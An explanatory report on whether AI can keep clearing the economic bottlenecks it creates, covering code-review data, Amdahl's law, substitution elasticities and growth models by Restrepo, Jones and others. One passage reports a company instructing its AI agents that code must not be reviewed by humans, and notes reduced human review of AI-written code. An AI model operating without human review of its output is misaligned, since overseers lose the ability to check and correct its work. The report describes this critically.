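# Can AI keep removing the scarcities it creates?

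## What is a bottleneck, and what exactly is being claimed?

Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to relocate scarcity rather than end it. Something is scarce when people want more of it than is available at a price of zero. On this view, when AI makes one kind of work cheap, whatever people need alongside that work becomes the new limit. The economist Alex Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that "the economics of scarcity won't disappear, it'll just relocate". He is thinking mainly of services such as teaching and care, where buyers value the human who provides them. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, point to physical inputs, such as electricity and water, and to human judgement and attention.

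Software already offers an example. Programmers submit new code as pull requests, which a colleague normally checks before the code joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked them, in June 2025, to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably accounts for only part of that increase, since the study's preferred estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain. Faster coding made reviewers scarce, because the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, roughly doubling the load on each reviewer. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes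 the code, who reviews it?*, reports the same shift in her team at Google, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports it at Anthropic, an AI company whose own model wrote more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026.

The objection is that AI can review code too. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The chain argument generalises from this case to the claim that sufficiently capable AI removes each bottleneck in turn, including those that its earlier successes exposed. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of advanced AI, asked how anyone could be confident that a given limit has no way round it, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever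 spent on any topic.

The review figures only partly support the objection. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how maintainable the code is. The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website and missed the rest. AI removes the bottleneck only to the extent that it does the reviewers' job, and it is hard to tell from these figures how far it did that and how far the company settled for less reviewing.

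### Bottlenecks, complements and substitutes

A bottleneck is the input or step that currently limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. In a bakery with one oven that bakes 40 loaves an hour and a baker who can knead dough for 60, the oven is the bottleneck. A machine that kneads dough for 600 loaves an hour would not increase output. A second oven would, but only to 60 loaves an hour, at which point kneading becomes the bottleneck and the machine is worth buying.

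A baker needs dough and oven time together, which makes them complements. Flour from one mill can replace flour from another, so the two flours are substitutes. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. For the two flours σ is very high, because a small price difference is enough to make the baker switch mills. For dough and oven time it is close to zero. Whenever σ is below one, the producer needs both inputs, and adding more of only one cannot raise output past a limit set by the amount of the other.

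Real bottlenecks often limit output less strictly than the oven does. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains code review through Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management doctrine according to which speeding up a step that is not the bottleneck leaves total output unchanged. The data it cites, gathered by the company Faros AI from over 10,000 developers, do not quite fit this theory. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, even though review time rose by 91%, but they completed only 21% more tasks. Review slowed these teams and may have cancelled much of the gain, but their output still rose.

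In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats intelligence as an input with complements. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks data or has to wait for cells to grow. But he adds that such limits tend to weaken over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution (σ) may be low this year and much higher in twenty years, because invention creates substitutes. Much of the dispute over the chain argument is about whether, and how quickly, AI can create substitutes for the inputs that limit it.

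### Scarcity can last while growth continues

Removing a bottleneck does not end scarcity. The bakery with ten ovens still pays for ovens, but they no longer limit the number of loaves.

Computing shows that a rising price can signal scarcity even while supply keeps growing. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Imas and the economist Phil Trammell in June 2026, pointed out that the world's stock of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold, yet transistors still cost money. He added that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although far more computing power now existed. His explanation was that each chip does more valuable work when it runs a smarter model.

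So Imas and a defender of the chain argument could both be right, since something may always have a price even while output rises without limit. A scarce thing counts against the chain argument only if it holds down the output of everything else, and a list of things that will still be expensive doesn't show that any of them will do so.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl gave an argument about how much a program gains from extra processors, and people now apply it to organisations and research. Let *p* be the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and *s* the factor by which it speeds that part up. The whole task then speeds up by

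S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As *s* grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this ceiling to AI agents, where *p* is the routine share of a job and 1 − *p* is the share that needs fresh human thought.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. Here *p* is 0.4. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the thinking and then the waiting.

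| Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16.7 |

If a project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six on other work, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years. That is nearly all the possible benefit, because even infinitely fast thinking would leave six years, a speed-up of 1.67. Most talk of bottlenecks relies on this arithmetic, which is correct as long as the six years stay fixed.

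Amdahl's formula does not rule out shortening the wait for experiments. An AI that thinks well might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better, run several at once, replace some with simulation, or design faster equipment. The benefit of shortening the wait grows as the other steps shrink. At the outset, halving the wait would have saved only three years in ten, but once thinking takes no time, it doubles the speed of the whole project. However, any part of the wait that nobody can shorten sets a new limit. If that part is one year, the project can never run at more than ten times its original speed.

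*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates a speed-up of about 100 times for mainly cognitive research tasks, and cites reports that automated laboratories could speed up physical tasks 10 to 100 times. If the thinking went 100 times faster and the waiting 10 times faster, the ten-year project would take under eight months. That is probably far too generous for medicine as a whole, because the laboratory figures come from work such as chemical synthesis and materials discovery, where a robot can start the next test as soon as the last one ends. Robots can do much less to speed up a trial that has to observe patients for years.

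Amdahl's formula also holds the size of the task constant. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors take on larger problems. A laboratory with unlimited thinking could likewise run 50 six-year projects at once. Each project would still take six years, but many more results would arrive each year. The laboratory would need benches, materials and staff for all 50 projects, and those may be the next bottleneck.

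### Three claims in one argument

People who make the chain argument may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

**AI can eventually remove every bottleneck.** To refute this claim, a critic needs an essential step that has no possible substitute and that no amount of intelligence can enlarge or speed up. Physical law is the natural place to look, and Amodei mentions the speed of light, the unpredictability of chaotic systems and the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase a bit. But current technology may be far from an absolute limit. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader roughly estimated that the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, used about ten million times that minimum energy. A limit that distant does not constrain progress today. A bottleneck that has lasted for decades does not refute the claim either,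 because "eventually" sets no date. For the same reason, the claim gives little guidance about any particular decade.

**AI removes each bottleneck fast enough to keep growth accelerating.** This is a much stronger claim. Suppose that clearing a bottleneck always doubles output. If each one takes ten years to clear, growth stays at about 7% a year, even though every bottleneck is eventually cleared. If they take ten years, then five, then two and a half, growth rises from 7% to 15% to 32%, which is past the usual threshold for explosive growth (world output rising by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate). If they take ten, twenty and forty years, growth falls below 2%, even though no bottleneck is permanent. So the claim is false if later bottlenecks take at least as long to clear as earlier ones without bringing larger gains. It is also false if growth levels off while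 AI keeps improving. AI researchers and economists seem to disagree mostly about this claim. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between an economist and a research scientist, Clancy and Besiroglu say that many people who work on AI expect dramatic change once it can do most cognitive work, while many economists doubt that the rate of change will rise so much.

**AI removes each bottleneck without human labour or permission.** A single essential step that still needs a person's work or consent would refute this claim. Better machines can replace a person's labour, but consent depends on what people decide, and a more capable machine does not automatically have it. In code review, for example, the developer Armin Ronacher argues that a machine able to write code should also review it, so that whatever reaches a human has already passed the most critical review available. But he notes that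 if machines cannot be accountable, people still have to understand what the machines produce. Others have dropped that condition. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The two positions differ over responsibility at least as much as over what AI can do.

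The pace of progress can also depend on people's consent. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen says he regards human imperfections and legal constraints as more binding than Amodei does, and therefore expects slower progress. Amodei holds that an AI with good values would not break laws to get around these constraints. It might help improve the rules for clinical trials, for example, but people would still have to adopt the changes.

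### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

All three claims concern "sufficiently capable" AI, and their plausibility depends heavily on what that means. Amodei's "powerful AI" is a fairly exact standard. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

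That standard covers cognitive work. It does not guarantee enough robots to lay cables, build factories or nurse patients, so human physical labour could become the bottleneck as soon as cognitive work was abundant. A more demanding standard adds all physical work at human level or better. Human labour would then limit output only where people insist on a human, and the other possible bottlenecks would be energy, materials, the time that physical and biological processes take, and consent. An argument from the cognitive standard to factories that build themselves therefore needs a further premise about robots. The cognitive standard might also be too low. Several LessWrong readers complained that Amodei stops near the level of the best humans, when AI might go far beyond it. He answers in a footnote that factors other than intelligence would limit the effect of the extra ability, but that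 is the point in dispute.

If "sufficiently capable" means "able to remove any bottleneck", the chain argument is true by definition and implies nothing about chips or clinical trials. Whenever a limit persisted, a defender could reply that the AI was not yet capable enough, so no observation could count against the claim. A critic's claim that there will always be a bottleneck would be equally empty, because every process has a step that currently limits it, even a process whose output doubles each month. To make a claim that could turn out false, a defender has to specify in advance what the AI can do, at what speed and cost, and with what machines, and a critic has to name the step that will still hold output down and say for how long.

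## What is the strongest case that AI keeps removing the scarcities it creates?

According to the chain argument, people clear bottlenecks by thinking of a solution, then putting labour and machines to work on it. If advanced AI makes thought, labour and machines plentiful, people will have plenty of what they use to end shortages. The argument has five premises.

1. Every bottleneck is a problem that someone could solve, either by producing more of the scarce input or by finding a way to need less of it.
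2. Solving such a problem takes intelligence, labour and capital (machines, buildings and tools).
3. AI supplies the intelligence, and AI in control of robots supplies the labour and builds the capital.
4. The worst bottleneck commands the highest price, so anyone looking for profit has a reason to work on it first. Economists call this pull on invention induced innovation.
5. Each solution enlarges the means for the next. Cheaper electricity runs more AI, for instance, and more AI designs better power stations.

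If all this is true, no bottleneck lasts, and later ones should fall faster than earlier ones.

The premise about labour separates AI from earlier inventions. A steam engine relieved a shortage of muscle power, but it could not design a better steam engine. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman explains the difference using growth theory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all the work people do. Standard growth models hold the number of workers roughly fixed in the short run and let capital accumulate. Investors add machines until another machine earns too little to be worth buying, because there are too few workers to go with it. If investment can produce workers as well as machines, that limit no longer applies.

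Shulman also has an explanation for why computers have not done this already. He says that historically, doubling the world's compute (its processing capacity) brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. His reason is that computers took over arithmetic and little else, and extra arithmetic is worth less and less while everything around it stays the same. He expects the fraction to rise from a fifth to one or beyond as computers become able to do more tasks. Observers could check that forecast well before AI can do everything.

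Premises 1 to 4 imply only that people and machines will keep clearing bottlenecks. Premise 5 is the only reason to expect them to do it faster and faster, and it does not cover delays that extra thought and labour cannot shorten.

### Amodei's version and the limits he concedes

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Processes in the outside world take time, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may be lacking. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers. Laws, habits and governments are also obstacles, and he thinks they have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. The laws of physics make some things impossible.

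He expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but "over time intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", even if most of them never disappear and physical laws remain fixed. He suggests doing this through better instruments and laboratory methods, and through new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around clinical trials.

Amodei's best evidence is that some past delays seem to have come from a shortage of ideas. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that someone clever enough to see the connections could make many more such discoveries. CRISPR is good evidence that a new idea can end some delays, but because he picked it with hindsight, it is much weaker evidence about how many.

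Amodei accepts only a weaker form of premise 5, because he expects these other factors to reduce the effect of AI that builds more powerful AI. His forecast for medicine is radical, with decades of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

### Shulman on cost disease and chip factories

Cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows slowly. Farming once made up most of the economy, but now that food is cheap, further gains in farming add little. If AI transformed half the economy, that half might likewise shrink as a share of spending, leaving the other half to dominate spending and hold back growth.

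In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman replies by asking what would be in the other half. People suggest management, marketing or entrepreneurship, but humans learn to do all of these, so an AI that can learn whatever humans can learn would do them too. He says that several capable economists who raised the objection were assuming an AI that fails at many human jobs, and that some later changed their views considerably.

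Manual work is a better candidate for a lasting scarcity. If nobody could build dexterous robots, people would do the manual work, directed by AI systems that saw and heard through their phones. Shulman thinks output would still expand enormously before the supply of workers ran out. He also doubts that dexterous robots will stay out of reach, since the human body is a machine that already does this work on about 100 watts.

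He also appeals to history. Cost disease followed the mechanisation of farming, and society still became hundreds of times richer. This is a good reply to the claim that cost disease caps output near today's level, but it is much weaker support for rapid growth, because the enrichment took about two centuries.

Interviewing Shulman, Rob Wiblin asks whether the years it takes to build chip factories would slow everything down. Shulman answers that TSMC, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, expand much less than they could because they face heavy losses if demand never comes. In an AI boom they would have little reason to worry about that. Finding and training skilled staff also takes time, but AI could guide unskilled workers through each step, and engineers could favour designs that are quick to build over designs that run efficiently for ten years. These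 are good reasons to expect faster building, but they don't establish how long a factory would still take once money and skill were no longer limits, and the pace of the whole chain could depend on that.

### What are the odds that some bottleneck holds?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine arguments against explosive growth from AI that can broadly replace human labour, and try to assign them probabilities. One argument is that output depends on inputs, such as land and energy, that investment cannot easily increase. They accept that these inputs must eventually limit growth, and ask whether this would happen soon enough to matter.

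They begin with history. Economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count roughly one new bottleneck in that time, limited population growth. A version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. This estimate is rough because it is based on one event.

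Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic when they consider specific inputs. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. They conclude that these limits would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. (A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, so growth would have to be faster in some years to pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth.) China has sustained growth of about 10% a year in its stock of factories and machines and reached about 15% at its fastest, and explosive growth would need only double that peak rate. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy technology that already worked. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that production bottlenecks are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale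 means a 10% to 33% probability that bottlenecks would block it.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%). If the objections were independent, and each "unlikely" one had a 20% chance of succeeding and each "very unlikely" one a 5% chance, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only about 27%. Yet they consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, because they think the objections are correlated. If intelligence is powerful enough to get round one bottleneck, it is probably powerful enough to get round the others.

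This restates the chain argument as a claim about probability, and it seems partly right. But the same correlation also works against the argument, because if AI did little about one stubborn bottleneck, that would be a reason to expect trouble with the rest. Intelligence is also not all that matters, since an AI that designs excellent power stations may be no better at getting permission to build them.

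### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He divides all useful work into tasks that people or computers can do. The amount done of any task is

X = L + Q/α,

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of human labour. If no computer can do the task, α is infinite. Restrepo then makes two large assumptions. AGI arrives, which he defines as α becoming finite for every task, and the total amount of compute grows without bound. The supply of human labour stays fixed.

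He distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as energy production, transport and science, must expand for output to grow without limit. Otherwise, an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay the same size as output grows without its price soaring. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples. A task can be a bottleneck in this sense without limiting output today.

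The proof that the economy automates all bottleneck work starts by supposing that society spreads its compute evenly over all tasks. Even with no human labour, doubling compute then doubles the amount of every task that gets done. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that this exactly doubles output, so output can grow without limit. If only people do a bottleneck task, the amount of that work cannot keep growing, because the number of people is fixed. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of the work must then rise without limit. The compute needed to automate the task has a finite cost, so the value of the work eventually exceeds that cost and automating it becomes worthwhile.

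In an invented economy, each unit of output needs one unit of planning and one unit of repair. Planning takes 1 unit of compute, repair by computer would take 9, and 100 workers can each do one unit of repair. As long as only people can do repairs, output stops at 100, however much compute there is. Once computers can do them, a unit of output made entirely by computers takes 10 units of compute, and each worker's repair saves 9. With 1,000 units of compute, output is (1,000 + 900)/10 = 190. With 10,000 units it is 1,090, and with 100,000 it is 10,090. The workers add 90 units each time, and the rest grows in proportion to compute.

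In this sense, output becomes linear in compute. In general, when all work is bottleneck work, output is *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is now total compute, *H* is the compute that human workers save and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work that people still do adds an amount that stays below a fixed limit.

Output therefore eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does research, growth rises to *g*(1 + 1/β), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing at 10% a year and β equal to 2, output grows at a constant 15% a year. Restrepo says that a growth explosion would require an explosion of compute. His model therefore supports the claim that AI eventually removes every bottleneck, but not the claim that it does so at an accelerating pace.

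### Which assumptions carry the result?

The answer largely follows from the assumptions that every task takes a finite amount of compute, that compute grows without bound, and that nothing else is scarce. Land and minerals do not appear in the equations. Restrepo lets *Q* stand for a bundle of compute and energy where physical work requires it, and remarks that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which is what a sceptic about the chain argument doubts.

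Unbounded compute is more plausible than it sounds. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity could rise from about 10²¹ operations a second to 10⁵⁴ in the long run. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 290 years. The practical worry is whether compute can keep growing nearly that fast.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise both problems in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's chapter. They point out that rare earth minerals might limit growth regardless of AGI, so AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also give evidence that chip progress has slowed. Ordinary processors' yearly performance gains fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If the cost of automating a task falls too slowly, firms may stop adding compute while people are still cheaper,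 and total compute would level off.

The chain argument is easier to defend if growth requires AI to do only a set of tasks that is enough for output to grow without bound, rather than every task. For example, AI may never replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle, but athletics can remain human without slowing growth elsewhere.

One example that Thompson and colleagues used to show that some abilities might need vastly more compute is now out of date. They noted that the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about working out unfamiliar rules, where the average person scores 62%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 72.9% for a combination of several models, and 68.8% for a single model at $3.64 a puzzle. AI passed this apparent limit within months. But grid puzzles are very different from physical work such as plumbing, so this is weak evidence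 about what physical work would cost.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking and grasping, tend to be very hard for computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) makes α infinite for some essential physical tasks. Workers then keep a constant share of income, and output grows more slowly than compute. If physical and cognitive work carry equal weight and the workforce and its productivity are fixed, compute growing at 20% a year raises output by only 10% a year.

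Even so, output never stops growing, because Bara uses a production function in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) is exactly one. If σ were below one, the fixed supply of workers would cap output.

It is hard to believe that no amount of compute could automate most physical work, since people grasp and carry things with finite brains and bodies. That limit is more plausible where the customer wants a human or the law requires one. More likely, physical work needs a large but finite amount of compute, so AI could certainly remove the bottleneck, but it might last a working lifetime. In Bara's example, compute grows about 22% a year, and computers have enough capacity to take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates depend heavily on the example's assumptions. It has only about 500,000 workers, and raising that to five billion would add 46 years to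 both dates. If compute instead doubled every year, with the original workforce, the 92 years would become 27.

### How delays add up

In Restrepo's model, clearing a bottleneck only requires waiting for algorithms to improve and compute to grow. In practice, people also have to build and test the solution. The table shows the total time to clear ten bottlenecks under different patterns of delay. The figures are illustrative and were invented for this report.

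| Delay for each bottleneck | Time to clear all ten (years) |
|---|---|
| 4 years, then 2, then 1, halving each time | just under 8 |
| 4, 2 and 1 years, then half a year each | 10.5 |
| 4 years each, one after another | 40 |
| 4 years each, with a chain of four that must run in order | 16 |
| 4 years each, all foreseen and tackled in parallel | 4 |

In the chain argument's ideal case, each delay is half as long as the one before. If the first lasts four years, the sum 4 + 2 + 1 + … never exceeds 8, so even an endless series of bottlenecks would be over in eight years. Shrinking delays don't always have a finite sum. Delays of 4, 2, 1⅓, 1 years and so on (4 divided by the bottleneck's position in the series) also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

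The delay in clearing each bottleneck probably can't shrink below some minimum. Amodei expects such a floor in biology, where experiments take a certain time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. With a floor, AI could not clear an endless series of bottlenecks by a fixed date, but growth could still be explosive. If each cleared bottleneck doubles output, growth reaches 30% a year once the delays fall to about 2.6 years. A floor of six months would not prevent that, while a floor of four years would limit growth to about 19% a year.

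Growth can also accelerate while delays stay constant, if the gains get larger. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when tasks are complements, automating the last few adds far more than automating the first few. Suppose that σ is one third, that AI takes over 1% of today's tasks each year, and that each automated task becomes practically free. By their formula, growth starts at 1.5% a year and doesn't reach 30% until 94 years later, when about 94% of the tasks are automated. For most of that time, it would be hard to tell this growth apart from what the sceptics expect.

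Working on bottlenecks in parallel saves the most time. Ten bottlenecks that each take four years to remove would take 40 years one after another, but only four if people foresaw all ten and had the means to work on them together. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent enough to pursue in parallel. Prices are a poor guide to future bottlenecks because they are highest for the one that limits output now. The baker whose single oven limits output has no reason yet to buy a faster kneading machine. To start early, someone has to predict the next shortage and pay to relieve it before it exists. Shulman says TSMC and ASML are reluctant to make that kind of bet.

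AI might make such predictions more reliable and the bets less risky. But some problems appear only once the previous solution is in use, as when a new drug turns out to have a side effect. For growth to keep accelerating, chains of such problems have to be short, or each step has to take a couple of years at most, unless solving them yields gains much larger than a doubling.

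## How much can one unremoved bottleneck hold back an economy?

While people work on clearing a bottleneck, the economy loses output. The size of the loss depends on how much one slow task can hold back all the others. Economists call an essential task a weak link if its low output holds down total output, however well the other tasks go. Their standard example is the O-ring, a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

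The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives part of the reason, which is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can invert it extremely fast.

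Aghion, Jones and Jones built this idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). The model takes the pace of automation as given, and tasks that are hard to improve may hold growth down however good machines become at the rest. Growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend this approach in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and fit it to American data going back to 1950.

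### What perfecting some tasks is worth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is below one, so the economy cannot do without any of them. Within a single task, labour and capital are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when firms switch from labour to capital, as when combine harvesters replaced farm workers who threshed grain by hand.

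Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let *A* be the output of those tasks, *B* the output of all the others and *Y* total output. Then

Y⁻ʳ = aA⁻ʳ + bB⁻ʳ, with r = (1 − σ)/σ,

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. Dividing both sides by Y⁻ʳ leaves two terms on the right that add up to one. In competitive markets, where every input earns what it adds to output, those terms equal the two groups' shares of total cost, *s* and 1 − *s*. Because *r* is positive when σ is below one, the first term vanishes as *A* becomes infinite. Y⁻ʳ therefore falls to 1 − *s* times its old value, which means that output rises by a factor of

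(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The gain depends only on σ and on how much the economy spends on those tasks today. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for work an AI could do through a computer. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case, and if only tasks worth 5% of costs remain unimproved.

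| σ | Infinite software (2% of costs) | Infinite cognitive work (a third of costs) | Infinite everything except 5% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | about 500 billion |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and give an 18% gain from cognitive work, slightly less than the formula yields. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's ceiling with cost shares instead of time shares.

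The ceiling disappears at σ = 1. Output is then proportional to AˢB¹⁻ˢ, so every doubling of *A* multiplies output by 2ˢ. For software, with its 2% share, each doubling adds 1.4%. Output can grow without limit, but doubling it would take 50 doublings of software, or about a million billion times as much software. A high σ therefore supports the claim that growth never has to stop much more than the claim that growth will be fast.

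The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps everyone in the same job. If machines did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining tasks. If they were all as good at those tasks as the people already there, which is a generous assumption, the labour available for the remaining human work would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. That is still a small gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

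### Is σ really that low?

The final gain depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If a bottleneck still makes up 5% of costs, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the final gain from 3.6-fold to 20-fold.

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ, the elasticity between tasks, must be lower because these estimates also reflect firms' ability to move tasks from workers to machines.

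The paper also finds evidence for a σ below one in the share of income that goes to computers. In American private business, that share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could easily replace other inputs, buyers would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

But the same share had risen during the late 1990s, from about 3.7%. In the model, the share rises when machines move into new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling cost of the old ones. The decline since 2000 is therefore good evidence about machines that take on new tasks slowly, but weaker evidence about AI if, as Shulman expects, AI keeps moving into new kinds of work.

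Software production shows a weak link more directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. The model would produce this gap if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release and σ were 0.5, or if coding made up half the cost and σ were 0.3. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% in the first case and 35% in the second. These estimates are rough because 180% is the top of a range and nobody has measured those cost shares for these projects. Some of the gap may be temporary if teams need time to reorganise the rest of their work around faster coding.

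### Bottlenecks inside research

Research matters more than most activities here because it produces ways to remove other bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also treats research as a set of tasks, and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress. About a third of research spending goes to instruments, computers, buildings and other non-staff costs. His main case corresponds to σ = 0.5.

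If machines became infinitely productive at every task this third pays for, research would go 2.25 times faster. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only 1.5. The results differ because the laboratory, no longer having to pay for those tasks, can spend its whole budget on the others and buy 1.5 times as much of them, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. However, better software does not replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If AI could do only half of the machines' share, research would go 1.44 times faster.

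The gains are much larger when AI takes over tasks from human researchers. The next table shows the most that infinitely productive machines could achieve under the same assumptions.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore out of reach until AI can do slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however productive it is at those tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity required falls quickly. If AI does 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become roughly 100 times more productive to achieve a tenfold speed-up, and if it does 80%, about ten times is enough. Benjamin Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform a field in which most human research tasks have to happen outside a computer. It could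 transform pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive.

How far we can trust these ceilings again depends on σ. Benjamin Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median σ close to 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study compared teams of different people, so it measured how well one researcher's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. A machine's strengths may make up for human weaknesses to a different degree, but the slow progress of fields that already have superhuman instruments suggests that σ is not high.

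He also describes a "double bottleneck", in which the slowest tasks hold back research in each field and the slowest fields then hold back the economy. Suppose AI makes half the economy, measured by spending, ten times as productive, while the other half becomes only 20% more productive. If σ is 0.5 and workers stay where they are, total output grows to only 2.1 times its original level.

A speed-up far below tenfold would still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, an increase by a factor of about 1.44, living standards would be 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times higher at 1.8%. So even if bottlenecks ruled out explosive growth, AI could still be one of the most important inventions in history.

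### Seventy years of removing weak links

These ceilings apply while the remaining tasks stay as they are. To predict how long that will last, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT, because official statistics supply almost everything else in their model but not this.

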